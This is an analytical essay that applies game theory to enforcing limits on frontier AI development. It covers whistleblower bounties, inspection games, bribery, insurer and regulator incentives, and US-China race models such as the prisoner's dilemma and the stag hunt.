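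In the basic example, each unit of final safety brings in 1 unit of revenue, which the companies split equally, and raising safety by x costs x². Without regulation, each company raises safety by 0.25, so the product ends up at 0.5. The generalist receives 0.25 in revenue from safety and spends 0.0625 on it, for a profit of 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 0.45, which the product already meets. If the generalist spends nothing on safety, the specialist must now bring the product up to 0.45 alone. The generalist then collects half of 0.45, or 0.225, at no cost. This is more than the 0.1875 it gets by investing, so it stops investing, and the final product is less safe than it was without the rule. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has the same effect.

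Laufer and colleagues prove that in every version of the model with quadratic costs where both companies would otherwise invest in both safety and performance, some weak minimum on the specialist will backfire. A minimum on the generalist alone never does. Suitable minimums on both can make both companies richer. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, each earns 0.25 from safety and the product is twice as safe as with no regulation. Each company was willing to invest more if it could rely on the other to do the same, and the minimums provide that assurance.

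The model doesn't include a race between rival labs, so it can't show whether a fine would stop one. But it does show that the penalty has to reach the company whose choices create the danger. A regime that fined only the businesses using frontier models could satisfy dM > g for all of them while the labs cut back on safety.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask what happens if the price falls on computing power itself. Competing developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance. The winner collects a prize unless there is a disaster, in which case everyone pays. Performance p and safety s depend on the computing power spent on each, written Xp and Xs:

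p = B × Xp^β and s = A × Xs^α × p^(−θ).

Here, s is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster. The exponents α and β measure how quickly extra computing power improves safety and performance, respectively, and A and B are constants. θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. For identical developers, a higher price of computing power makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β.

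This happens because a higher price makes developers buy less computing power for both safety and performance. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold for θ is 1, and developers halve both kinds of spending. If θ is 1.5, the odds of safety rise by about 19%, because less capable systems are much easier to make safe. If θ is 0.5, the odds fall by about 16%, because the cut in safety work matters more than the cut in performance. Jensen and colleagues found the result by computing equilibria for many combinations of values, but they have not proved that it always holds in the model.

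Changing the price of computing power for only one developer has less predictable effects. If its computing power is cheap enough, its rivals can hardly compete, and it can afford to spend heavily on safety. A modest subsidy may instead lead the others to cut corners on safety to keep up. A regime that fined some developers and spared others would also change their relative costs, so it could carry the same risk.

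A tax on every unit of computing power raises computing costs even for developers who never come near the line, and it may make their systems less safe. A fine that applies only above the line leaves those developers' computing costs unchanged.

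## Checking those who report, insure and punish

The developer's test takes the chance of punishment, d, as given, but d depends on the choices of informers, insurers, courts and regulators.

### How a fine-insured bounty works

Robin Hanson describes the fine-insured bounty in *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime* and in the slides *Privatizing Crime Detecting & Enforcing*. The state still decides what counts as a crime and sets a fine and a bounty for each. Everyone must carry insurance large enough to cover almost any fine they might incur, and an insurer can't drop a client before a known renewal date. Insurer and client agree on the premium, how closely the insurer may watch the client, and the client's punishment if convicted.

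Under Hanson's proposal, anyone may gather evidence of a crime at their own expense and take it to court. The first person to convince the court collects the bounty from the state, and the offender's insurer pays the fine. Hanson hopes that competition among bounty hunters will stop them from quietly agreeing to ignore an offence, as police and prosecutors can.

Andrew Quinn's version for AI relies on an offender's colleagues to report the work. Insurers can also use evidence too weak to prove an offence. They might charge a higher premium to someone with a history of buying AI chips, much as they do to a driver with a history of running red lights.

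### Will somebody on the staff report?

Suppose a forbidden project has n staff, and each reports it with chance p, whatever the others do. The chance that everyone stays silent is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that somebody reports is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Quinn's 2025 post misprints this formula. If each of 100 staff has a 1% chance of reporting, the chance that at least one reports is 63%. At 3% each, it is 95%. With only 10 staff at 3% each, it falls to 26%, so a developer can make a report less likely by letting fewer people know what they are working on.

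*Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* uses the same formula for the chance that a conspiracy leaks in a given period. Without a bounty, leaks seem to be slow. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* estimates that insiders would expose a conspiracy of a few thousand people within decades, and one of hundreds of thousands in under five years. A forbidden training run might take a few hundred people a few months, so the bounty has to raise p far above its ordinary level.

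The formula also assumes that staff decide independently, which colleagues rarely do. Suppose that half of all labs have loyal staff who never report, and that in the other half each person has a 6% chance of reporting. The average chance per person is still 3%, but the chance that anyone on a team of 100 reports drops from 95% to 50%. A developer can lower that chance further by hiring for loyalty.

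Staff may also each wait for someone else to report. Suppose, for illustration, that each of them gains 10 if the project is exposed, whoever reports it, and that an informer loses 5 by reporting. Reporting is then worthwhile only if the chance that nobody else will report is at least one half. In the equilibrium where all staff behave alike, each member of a team of two reports with a probability of 50%, so the chance that somebody reports is 75%. In a team of 100, each reports with a probability of only 0.7%, and the chance that somebody reports falls to 50%. A larger team is therefore less likely to produce a report, whereas the formula with p fixed gives a larger team a higher chance.

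Rewarding only the informer changes this calculation. *Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility* (Choo, Grimm and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which close to 60% of insiders reported wrongdoing when nobody else could. The share fell to 20% when another insider could also report and the only reason to do so was altruistic, but it did not fall when reporting was in the insider's own interest. A bounty for whoever proves the offence first should work at least as well, since anyone who waits may lose it to a colleague.

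Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, also favour paying informers. They recommend protection from retaliation, anonymous reporting and advice for people who are still deciding whether to report. Their cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. All 30 involve people who spoke up, so they can't show how many others kept quiet or what would have changed their minds.

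Staff must also be able to recognise an offence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends making sure that potential whistleblowers know enough to report signs of a violation. For a more secure channel, it suggests that employees visit a building guarded by the verifier. The developer could still lie about who the relevant employees are.

### Why a larger fine may not deter

Outsiders have to pay to search before they know whether there is anything to find. Suppose an enforcer spends 2 on an inspection and gains 10 if it catches a developer racing. The developer gains 20 by racing but pays a fine of 40 if it is caught. The table shows the illustrative payoffs, with the developer's first.

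| Developer's choice | Enforcer inspects | Enforcer does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Race | −20, 8 | 20, 0 |
| Restrain | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

No cell of this table is a Nash equilibrium. If the developer restrains itself, the enforcer saves money by not inspecting. Without inspections, the developer races. Inspection then becomes worthwhile, which makes the developer restrain itself again. In the only equilibrium, each side randomizes between its two choices, with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by switching.

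Let s be the chance that the developer races. The enforcer gets 10s − 2 on average from inspecting and 0 from not inspecting, so it is indifferent when s = 2/10, or 20%. Let d be the chance that the enforcer inspects. The developer gets 20 − 40d on average from racing and 0 from restraint, so it is indifferent when d = 20/40, or 50%.

The fine does not appear in the calculation of s. If the fine doubles to 80, the developer still races 20% of the time, but the enforcer inspects only 25% of the time. At a fine of 400, it inspects 5% of the time. In every case the price dM is 20, the developer's gain, because inspections become rarer as the fine grows. Becker's rule of raising M until dM exceeds the gain works only if d does not change.

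Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, proved this result for a general version of the game. He called the mistake of treating an enforcer as a risk that doesn't respond to others' behavior the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", after the castaway who thought he was alone on his island. He applied the argument to regulated industries and speeding drivers. He also showed that rewarding people for obeying the law has no effect on offending in this game, because it too just makes enforcement rarer. Reducing offending requires changing the enforcer's payoffs.

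A bounty for enforcers can reduce offending. In equilibrium, the rate of offending equals the cost of an inspection divided by the value of a catch to the enforcer. If an inspection costs 2, a bounty of 50 cuts the rate from 20% to 4%. If the law sets the bounty at a fifth of the fine, raising the fine from 50 to 250 raises the bounty from 10 to 50. The larger fine then reduces offending because it gives enforcers more reason to inspect.

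Even 4% may be too much for a line that nobody is ever supposed to cross. Universal restraint is not an equilibrium of this game as long as inspection costs anything, because nobody would pay to inspect developers who were all obeying. Staff are better placed than outside hunters because they see the work without searching for it and can decide whether to report once they know of an offence. If the bounty exceeds what they would lose by reporting, their threat to report is credible even when every developer shows restraint.

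Experiments suggest that people only partly follow the logic of the inspection game. In Rauhut and Junker's *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (2009), 196 people played a version in which participants could steal from each other and inspectors could pay to check on them. Raising the punishment from 6 points to 25 should in theory have cut inspections from 83% to 20% and left thefts at 50%. Inspections fell by less than that, and thefts fell too. Fines were also effective in the inspection experiment in *Encouraging compliance* (2014). A larger fine may therefore deter in practice, but an AI company with a legal department is probably better than a participant in an experiment at noticing that inspections have become rare.

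The bounty's advantage also depends on who moves first. Andreozzi (2004), in *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime*, found that if the inspector commits to a policy before offenders choose, stronger incentives to enforce the law lead to more offences. The table can show one way this might happen if the enforcer also loses 6 whenever the developer races. Inspecting half the time deters the developer and costs the enforcer 1 on average. If the enforcer inspects slightly less often, the developer races, and the enforcer gains about 4 from catches after inspection costs but loses 6, for a net loss of about 2. It therefore prefers to deter. If a catch is worth 50 instead of 10, the enforcer nets about 18 by letting the developer race, so it prefers that. A single large enforcer could hold inspections down in this way, but a small bounty hunter could not, because its competitors would go on inspecting.

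### Buying silence

A bounty hunter who has proof of a violation can take a bribe from the offender instead of reporting it. Extinction Bounties gives the example of a lab that faces a $50 million fine, of which the hunter would receive $10 million. If the lab offers $15 million for silence, the hunter gets $5 million more than the bounty and the lab saves $35 million. Any bribe between $10 million and $50 million leaves both better off than a conviction would. If such deals became routine at $15 million, the effective penalty M would be $15 million instead of the legal $50 million.

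Setting the bounty equal to the fine leaves no room for a bribe, but a lab that learns a bounty hunter is about to catch it can ask a friend to report it first. The lab pays the $50 million fine, the friend hands back the $50 million bounty, and the lab loses only its legal costs. Landes and Posner (1974), in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, give the example of a thief who steals property worth $10 and faces a 1% chance of a $1,000 fine, an expected penalty of $10 per theft. If the thief can always turn himself in just before capture, collect the reward and return the property, each theft costs him an average of 10 cents. Barring offenders from claiming the reward doesn't help much, because they can act through somebody else.

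A bounty between these extremes limits both tricks. The table shows the minimum a lab would have to pay for each trick when the fine is $50 million, ignoring legal costs.

| Bounty | Bribing one hunter | Having a friend report | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $10 million | $40 million | $10 million |
| $25 million | $25 million | $25 million | $25 million |
| $40 million | $40 million | $10 million | $10 million |
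| $50 million | $50 million | Nothing | Nothing |

A bounty of half the fine works best, but a caught lab may still escape half the penalty, so to be safe the state would have to set the fine at twice what deterrence would otherwise require. A bounty larger than the fine would be worse than any in the table because, as Hanson points out, insurers and hunters could then arrange crimes and share the difference.

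In *Bounty Hunter Blackmail*, Hanson replies that deals for silence are hard to make. An insurer that buys off one hunter can't be sure that another won't find the same evidence, or that the first won't sell it again. The hunter may be bluffing and recording the conversation to create evidence of guilt. Payments have to be spread over time, since a blackmailer can come back for more. Hanson expects hunters to settle for much less than the fine on average, which makes the deals unattractive to hunters but cheap for the offender.

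If the fine is more than about three times the bounty, Hanson would ban such deals, along with most contact between hunters and insurers. Existing reward schemes exceed that ratio. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines their tips contribute to, so the fine is always more than three times the reward. Hanson concedes that a ban on contact would also stop hunters from warning insurers about crimes before they happen.

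Hanson leaves the problem of amateurs unsolved. People who come across evidence in their ordinary lives could evade the ban more easily than professionals. He suggests that we might not mind, because his concern is the cost of enforcement and amateurs spend little on finding crimes. In an AI regime, however, the most important informers, the developer's own staff, are amateurs. No law can forbid them to talk to their employer, and the employer can hide a bribe in a bonus or in shares that vest over several years.

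The best protection against bribery is having many people who know about the violation. Any one of them could collect the whole $10 million bounty if the others stay silent, so the lab has to pay each of them at least that much. Silencing five people costs $50 million, as much as the fine, and silencing 100 costs $1 billion. But if each person expects to lose $8 million in future earnings by informing, a $2 million bribe is enough, and the lab can silence ten people for $20 million. By reducing that expected loss, the protections that Beri and Baker recommend also make bribery more expensive.

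### Too much enforcement or too little

Landes and Posner were responding to a proposal by Becker and the economist George Stigler to let private enforcers keep the fines they win. The proposal had precedent in England, which for centuries had no public prosecutors. When an offence carried a fine, the enforcer and the Crown shared the money. England gradually abandoned this system in the nineteenth century.

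Landes and Posner's main result is that private enforcers would enforce too much. Suppose an offence does $10 million of harm and it's enough to catch one offender in ten. The fine should then be $100 million, which lets the state deter offenders without spending much on detection. But if private enforcers keep the fine, each conviction earns them $100 million. More of them enter until they spend an average of $100 million per conviction and catch more than one offender in ten, so the high fine no longer saves money on detection.

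A single private enforcer would pursue fewer offenders than competing ones would, because it would recognize that convictions deter future offenders and so reduce its future income. Landes and Posner find that even a monopoly would enforce too much, though with less waste. A bounty below the fine, or a tax on enforcers, could bring enforcement down to the right level, but either would make bribery profitable again because the enforcer would keep less than the offender's fine.

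Excessive spending on detection is a weak objection to a frontier AI regime if one offence could cause a catastrophe. Landes and Posner's point about badly drafted rules is more serious. Almost every law forbids some harmless conduct because nobody can foresee every case, and public officials deal with this by ignoring harmless violations. A bounty hunter has no reason to ignore them if the bounty is the same. Extinction Bounties proposes a slightly vague line between legal and illegal research, which would let hunters sue over any research that might be illegal. Courts could dismiss such cases, but then judges would have the discretion that the bounty was meant to take away from officials.

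Private enforcement can also produce too little investigation. If one hunter pays for a long investigation and another files suit first with the same evidence, the investigator may earn less than the work cost. This could be a serious problem when proving a secret training run takes months. In *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, Hanson considers giving hunters temporary exclusive rights over the evidence they collect. Rewards may also be too small, because each conviction deters other potential offenders but the informer receives nothing for that benefit. Landes and Posner note that a reward far above 100% of the extra tax collected might be appropriate if the goal were to enforce tax law until the last dollar spent brought in only a dollar of revenue. When they wrote, the US tax authorities paid informers at most 10%.

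They are less worried that hunters would frame innocent people, because proving a true charge is usually easier than proving a false one, and because police and prosecutors also fabricate cases. Extinction Bounties adds that a hunter gets paid only after a conviction. That discourages baseless accusations, though a company may still have to spend heavily to defend itself against a plausible one.

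### The insurer after the offence

Extinction Bounties' *But Who Would Insure a Criminal?* argues that insurers would become "the ultimate private regulators". They would charge dishonest clients unaffordable premiums, and if an insurer dropped a client, bounty hunters would know whom to investigate.

Once an offence has happened, however, the insurer gains from hiding it. It still owes the fine for anything the client did while insured, so dropping the client would lead hunters to evidence that could cost the insurer billions. It does better to renew the policy at a higher premium and say nothing. Hanson's rule that insurers may leave only at renewal stops them from dropping a client as soon as they suspect an offence, but it doesn't make them report their suspicions.

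A discount for confession might give insurers a reason to report offenses. Hanson proposes lowering the fine when an offender or its insurer comes forward quickly, in which case nobody collects a bounty. In the earlier illustrative case, the developer would gain $20 billion and face a 50% chance of a $50 billion fine. Concealment costs the insurer an expected $25 billion, so it will confess if the reduced fine is less than that. The reduced fine must also exceed $20 billion, or the developer could commit the offense, confess and keep a profit. A fine of $22 billion satisfies both conditions. A suitable reduced fine exists whenever the expected fine for concealment exceeds the developer's gain.

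The discount works only if the insurer learns of the offence and still expects a real chance of punishment. If bribes have reduced its expected loss from concealment to $10 billion, it won't confess and pay a $22 billion fine. Corruption among informers would therefore also weaken the insurer's incentive to confess.

### The regulator that would rather not punish

A public agency with the sole right to prosecute can effectively cancel a law by not enforcing it, or it can enforce the law selectively. Landes and Posner mention tax enforcement that was harsher on a government's opponents than on its supporters, and enforcement against every firm in a market except one. Bounties weaken this power because a bounty hunter can take a case to court without the agency's consent.

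If regulators remain in charge, their pay has to make punishment worthwhile for them. Rewarding them for each unsafe company they catch can fail to do this. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models private regulators whom the government licenses to oversee AI companies. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good detection methods, and the companies see its decision before choosing how safe to be.

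In the main example, good detection costs a regulator 1 and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, and the government offers the regulator 1.2 per catch. If the regulator invests in detection, companies behave safely, so it catches nobody and loses 1. If it doesn't invest, it gets 0. Regulators therefore stop investing, and companies become unsafe again.

Bova and colleagues propose "vigilant incentives" instead. The government pays every regulator 1.2 but takes the money back if it discovers an unsafe company that the regulator missed. A regulator that invests gets 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, because its companies are safe. One that doesn't invest gets 0, because its companies are unsafe and it catches none of them. In simulations of this scheme in which regulators and companies copied whatever was succeeding, many but not all regulators invested.

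The scheme needs a government that can discover what its regulators have missed. That may be possible when a company sells a model to the public, but much harder when it uses the model only in secret. A government that sees only the number of catches can't easily judge its regulators, because few catches may mean either that developers are obeying or that nobody is looking. For example, inspecting 10% of developers when 90 are racing and inspecting 90% when 10 are racing both produce an average of nine catches. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* shows that when several levels of monitoring lead to the same number of catches, an authority can get the agent who does the monitoring to choose only the lowest of those levels. A higher expected punishment can then reduce deterrence. The result reverses if the agent strongly wants to curb crime for its own sake, which is a reason to choose regulators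 who care about the danger.

The threat of losing pay can also push a regulator to act when, as in Basu's example, it knows about an offence but prefers to ignore it. However, the government has to take the pay away, and it may also want to spare the offender. Bounty hunters can bypass the regulator, but they still need a judge to convict and a treasury to pay them, and a government that wants the forbidden model built can stop the payments.

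## Checking two rival governments: does each restrain if the other does?

Whether a government wants the forbidden model built depends largely on what it expects its main rival to do. A regime that binds the United States and China has to pass the same test as one that binds developers. It is stable only if neither country would gain by letting its developers cross the line while the other keeps its own below it.

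### Two countries and one prize

In the single-round game of Abraham and colleagues, exactly one of two countries will develop AGI, and it gets a payoff of A. The other country gets a smaller payoff, B, which is still positive because that country can adopt the technology later. If both restrain or both race, each has a 50% chance of developing AGI. If only one restrains, its chance is x, which is below 50%. If either country races, both lose c, which represents the shared catastrophic harm from misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

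Restraint in this model means developing AGI without cutting back on safety, so a restrained country may still win. If its rival restrains, a country that races raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. That is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B) and costs it c. Mutual restraint is therefore a Nash equilibrium when

c > (0.5 − x)(A − B).

Suppose A = 100, B = 20, x = 0.3 and c = 10 (illustrative figures in arbitrary units). Two restrained countries get 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60 each, and two racing countries get 10 less, or 50 each. A country that races alone gets 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 − 10 = 66, and its restrained rival gets 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 − 10 = 34. Mutual restraint is therefore not an equilibrium, because either country gains 6 by racing while the other restrains. Racing is also better when the other country races (50 rather than 34), so this is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries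 race.

If c were above 16, mutual restraint would be an equilibrium without any penalty, though mutual racing would be one too. The same would be true if B rose above 50, which would make coming second less of a loss, or if x rose above 0.375, which would make restraint less damaging to a country's chances.

The two countries in the model have identical payoffs and beliefs, which Abraham and colleagues list among its limitations. Real rivals differ, and the condition has to hold for each of them. If one country is ahead, it might have an 80% chance of being first when both restrain, and a 90% chance if it races alone. The country behind could raise its own chance from 20% to 50% by racing alone. With the other figures unchanged, the leader would gain 8 from racing alone, less than the catastrophe cost of 10, so it restrains. The country behind would gain 24, so it races unless the regime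 deters it.

### Adding a price

Abraham and colleagues do not penalize racing, so the table extends their model by subtracting a penalty dM, of 10 or 20, from the payoff of any country that races.

| Choices | No penalty | Price of 10 | Price of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 60, 60 | 60, 60 | 60, 60 |
| Country 1 races, Country 2 restrains | 66, 34 | 56, 34 | 46, 34 |
| Country 1 restrains, Country 2 races | 34, 66 | 34, 56 | 34, 46 |
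| Both race | 50, 50 | 40, 40 | 30, 30 |

Any price above 6 makes mutual restraint an equilibrium. But at a price of 10, a country that expects its rival to race still does better by racing (a payoff of 40, against 34 for restraint), so mutual racing is also an equilibrium. It remains one until the price exceeds 16. If the chance of punishment is one half, the penalty must exceed 12 to make mutual restraint an equilibrium and 32 to stop mutual racing from being one.

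The two thresholds differ by c, the catastrophe cost. A country that breaks a working pact brings this cost on itself, which partly deters it. If its rival is already racing, the country faces the cost whatever it does, so only the price can deter it. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026), which Moon wrote with Tobias Sytsma, reports a similar limit. A state that would share in the catastrophe it risks is partly deterred from cheating, but cheating that aims only at reaching AGI first has to be detected to be deterred.

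The second threshold also assumes that someone still enforces the penalty when both countries race. A court can fine two developers for the same offence, but two governments usually have to punish each other, and if both are racing, each would be punishing the other for something it was also doing. If neither punishes the other, each gets 50 by racing and 34 by restraining, so mutual racing remains an equilibrium however large the nominal penalty is. If racers are penalized only half as often when both race, the penalty has to exceed 32 rather than 16.

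Paying the penalty to the country that restrained would avoid this problem. If a country that raced alone owed the penalty to its rival, and nobody paid when both raced, the rival would get 34 plus the penalty. That is more than the 50 it would get by racing too, as long as the penalty exceeds 16. But somebody would still have to make a government pay when it was about to win the race.

The US defence think tank NIPP (2026) expects China to sign an agreement and cheat, because American law would make American companies comply while the Communist Party made sure that Chinese ones did not. NIPP compares this to German evasion of the Versailles Treaty and to Soviet conduct under nuclear arms control. In the table, that outcome gives China 66 and the United States 34. With these figures, a price of more than 6 would deter China even if the United States always complied, but the chance of catching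 a secret project limits how high the price can be. NIPP's objection is therefore strongest against a treaty with weak inspection.

### Is the race a stag hunt?

In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay, a philosophy teacher argues that fear of losing control of AI can make restraint stable without a penalty. The essay compares the AI race to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Each hunter does best by hunting whatever they expect the other to hunt, so both hunting the stag and both hunting rabbits are equilibria, though both hunters prefer the stag.

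In the essay's model, two sides decide whether to build a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. If neither builds, nothing changes and both get 0. If the winner keeps control of its AI, it gains w at the loser's expense, and the loser loses w. With probability q the winner loses control, and both sides suffer a harm of h. Building alone is then worth (1 − q)w − qh, which is less than 0 once

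q > w / (w + h).

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the crossover is at 10%. The table uses w = 10 and h = 90 to show the game below and above that point.

| Choices | 5% chance of doom | 20% chance of doom |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Side 1 builds, Side 2 does not | 5, −14 | −10, −26 |
| Both build | −4.5, −4.5 | −18, −18 |

At 5%, each side would build if the other held back (5 against 0), so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, neither would (−10 against 0), so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. But each side would still build if it expected the other to (−18 against −26), so the game is a stag hunt.

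The essay answers the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence could work only if the chance of doom was well above 50%. That figure is right only if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good. As evidence that decision-makers take the danger seriously enough, the essay cites the heads of AI companies. Amodei and Musk have put the chance of doom at 10% or more, and Hassabis has called it probably non-negligible. These statements are fair evidence about companies but weak evidence about governments, and the essay concedes that a speech in which Xi Jinping mentioned loss of control is hard to interpret.

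A reader of the essay raised a different objection, that someone who expects superintelligence to stop ageing may see it as the difference between dying and living more or less forever. If that person valued winning at 90 instead of 10, the crossover would rise from 10% to 50%. The author replies that government leaders probably don't count on living longer, though the heads of companies might.

Other writers have reached the same structure from different starting points. Abraham and colleagues call it a coordination game. Fortune (2026) had already published a comparison of the US–China contest to a stag hunt in January. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), the United States and China start in a prisoner's dilemma where both end up sabotaging each other, and only adding cumulative existential risk creates conditions in which they might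 cooperate. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary of the paper by Roussel and colleagues, separates the claim that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest under certain conditions from the question of whether those conditions hold today.

Restraint also means different things in the essay and the RAND model. In the RAND model, restrained countries still develop AGI, so one of them will come second. The worse it is to come second, the greater the temptation to race. If B fell from 20 to −100 because the loser would be dominated, the price needed for mutual restraint would rise from 6 to 30. In the essay, restraint means that nobody builds, so fear of losing gives neither side a reason to break the pact. On these assumptions, two governments that fear losing would find a complete halt easier to sustain than a slower race.

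### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, which is that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on the decision to race. In Tan's model, either of two countries can deploy an AGI worth V at a cost of I. The AGI is safe with probability π, and otherwise both countries suffer ruin, R. If the winner takes everything, the two countries expect

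first to deploy: πV − (1 − π)R − I

left behind: −(1 − π)R.

The ruin term is the same in both lines, so it cancels. Deploying first is better than being left behind whenever πV > I, however large R is. Deployment is worthwhile in itself only if πV > I + (1 − π)R. Tan calls the range between these two conditions the "suicide region", because countries in it rush to deploy an AGI they expect to leave them worse off.

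Suppose, for illustration, that π is 80%, I is 8 and R is 100. A country then prefers to go first if V is above 10, but it expects to gain from deployment only if V is above 35. At V = 20, it expects to lose 12 by going first and 20 by being left behind. If R doubles to 200, the expected losses rise to 32 and 40. Going first is still better by 8, and the top of the suicide region rises from 35 to 60. The greater danger widens the range of V in which a country launches at an expected loss, but it prevents no launches because the threshold for going first is still 10.

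A country that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has another reason to hurry. If it thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, going first reduces its expected loss from ruin by 10% of R. With R at 100, that adds 10 to the advantage of 8. Ruin no longer cancels out, so a government that fears it more is more eager to go first. Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of Amodei, Musk and Altman, who have each partly justified their company's part in the race by pointing to others' failings.

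### Why the two arguments disagree

Tan attributes the difference from the RAND model to timing. Abraham and colleagues describe countries that have yet to decide whether to race, while Tan describes countries already racing. The RAND figures in the table show why this matters, giving a country's gain from racing instead of restraining when there is no penalty, for three values of c.

| Shared catastrophe cost c | Gain if the rival restrains | Gain if the rival races |
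|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 16 |
| 20 | −4 | 16 |
| 1,000 | −984 | 16 |

If a country expects its rival to restrain, racing would create the catastrophe risk, so a large enough c deters it. If it expects its rival to race, it faces the risk either way, and c drops out of its decision. The stag hunt essay uses the first column of gains to show that mutual restraint can be stable, while Tan's result corresponds to the second column. The same payoffs can produce both results.

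Tan's own figures can be read the same way. At V = 20, a country that deploys expects to lose 12, but if nobody deployed it would lose nothing. It deploys only because it expects to be left behind otherwise. When discussing verification, Tan allows that the leading country can ignore the competition and wait until deployment is worthwhile in itself if reliable monitoring shows that a rival won't be able to deploy for a long time.

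So the practical disagreement is about what the United States and China expect of each other. The AI dialogue they have agreed to hold includes no verification, which makes Tan's starting point more realistic for now. Restraint may still be possible, but fear of catastrophe won't produce it unless something first changes those expectations. A price above 16 would produce restraint even if expectations stayed the same, provided that racers still had to pay it.

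When a rival is already racing, the catastrophe cost cancels out of a country's choice only if a second racer adds nothing to the danger. Abraham and colleagues make this assumption too, and they note that changing it would change the game. Suppose the catastrophe cost is 10 when one country races and 15 when both do. The gain from joining a race then falls from 16 to 11, because joining adds 5 to the country's own catastrophe cost. If the cost were 30 when both raced, a country would prefer to restrain if its rival raced (34 against 30), but would still race if its rival restrained (66 against 60). In equilibrium, one country would race while the other restrained. The stag hunt essay makes a related point in a reply to a reader. If the loser's AI could also cause doom, and the danger were high enough, mutual restraint would be the only equilibrium.

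The extra danger a second racer adds is therefore as important as the total danger. If any uncontrolled superintelligence could end the world, two careless projects are more dangerous than one. But if the first AI can suppress all later ones, as the essay assumes in its main model, the second project may add little danger.

### Tan's remedies as a price

Tan proposes a penalty that falls only on the deploying country. The country would post money in advance, in escrow or through a catastrophe bond, and forfeit it if it deployed an AGI without independent safety certification. Tan calculates that the stake should be 2R, twice the cost of global ruin, so that the country deploys only when doing so would benefit the two countries taken together, but accepts that nobody could post that much.

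A stake much smaller than Tan's 200 can deter a particular launch. At V = 20, a country gains 8 by launching first instead of being left behind. In Tan's formula, it loses its stake only if the AGI proves unsafe, which has a 20% chance, so a stake above 40 would deter it. In Tan's description, the country forfeits its stake for any uncertified launch, so a stake above 8 would be enough.

Tan's other remedy is to share the prize. If the winner had to hand over half of AGI's value, nobody would gain by going first. At V = 20, a quarter would be enough. In the RAND example, if the winner promised to transfer more than 15 of its 100 to the loser, the gap between A and B would fall below 50 and mutual restraint would be stable. Mutual racing would also remain an equilibrium unless the transfer was at least 40, the amount that leaves both with 60. However, no one might be strong enough to make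 the winner keep such a promise.

### Does the danger grow with the prize?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that whatever makes superintelligence worth racing for also makes the race disastrous. A state would race, they reason, because it expected to gain a decisive military advantage, but rivals that also expected this would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of it could overpower their country's institutions, so an American victory might end American democracy.

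Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", also called a stag hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Their table swaps the payoffs for the case where only one defects. With the swap corrected, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets 0, so each state does best by matching the other.

Tan's cancellation does not apply to two of their three dangers. A pre-emptive attack hits the country that is racing, and a domestic seizure of power happens in the country that wins. Losses like these discourage racing in the same way as a price. In the RAND example, subtracting another 7 from the payoff of whoever races would make mutual restraint stable without any treaty penalty. But a leader who expects to control the superintelligence may welcome the concentration of power, and the threat of an attack deters only if the rival would really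 carry it out.

The argument in *The Manhattan Trap* is weaker where Katzke and Futerman infer that a non-negligible chance of disaster is enough for each state to hold back if it trusts the other to do so. Each state must also prefer a world in which nobody builds superintelligence to one in which it alone does. For that, the danger has to exceed the gain from racing alone, and the paper does not estimate either. In the stag hunt essay's model, a side that trusted its rival completely would still build at a 5% chance of doom, which is hardly negligible.

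In one of its examples, whether the United States builds a superintelligence depends on how likely it thinks China is to build one. The United States believes that it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds, and that there is a 20% chance China will build if it doesn't. It regards Chinese dominance as just as bad as losing control, so it builds. If it put the chance of a Chinese project at 5%, it would hold back. Katzke and Futerman infer that verification could work even if it were far from perfect, and that a treaty would need hardly any enforcement. The inference about enforcement holds only in a stag hunt. In the RAND example, where restraint fails by 6, a country would cheat even if it were certain that its rival would comply.

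Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, also hold that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that governments can constrain frontier AI development and deployment in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. The first claim depends on the second, because even in a stag hunt, restraint is rational only for a state that expects its rival to restrain too.

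### When the prize is very large

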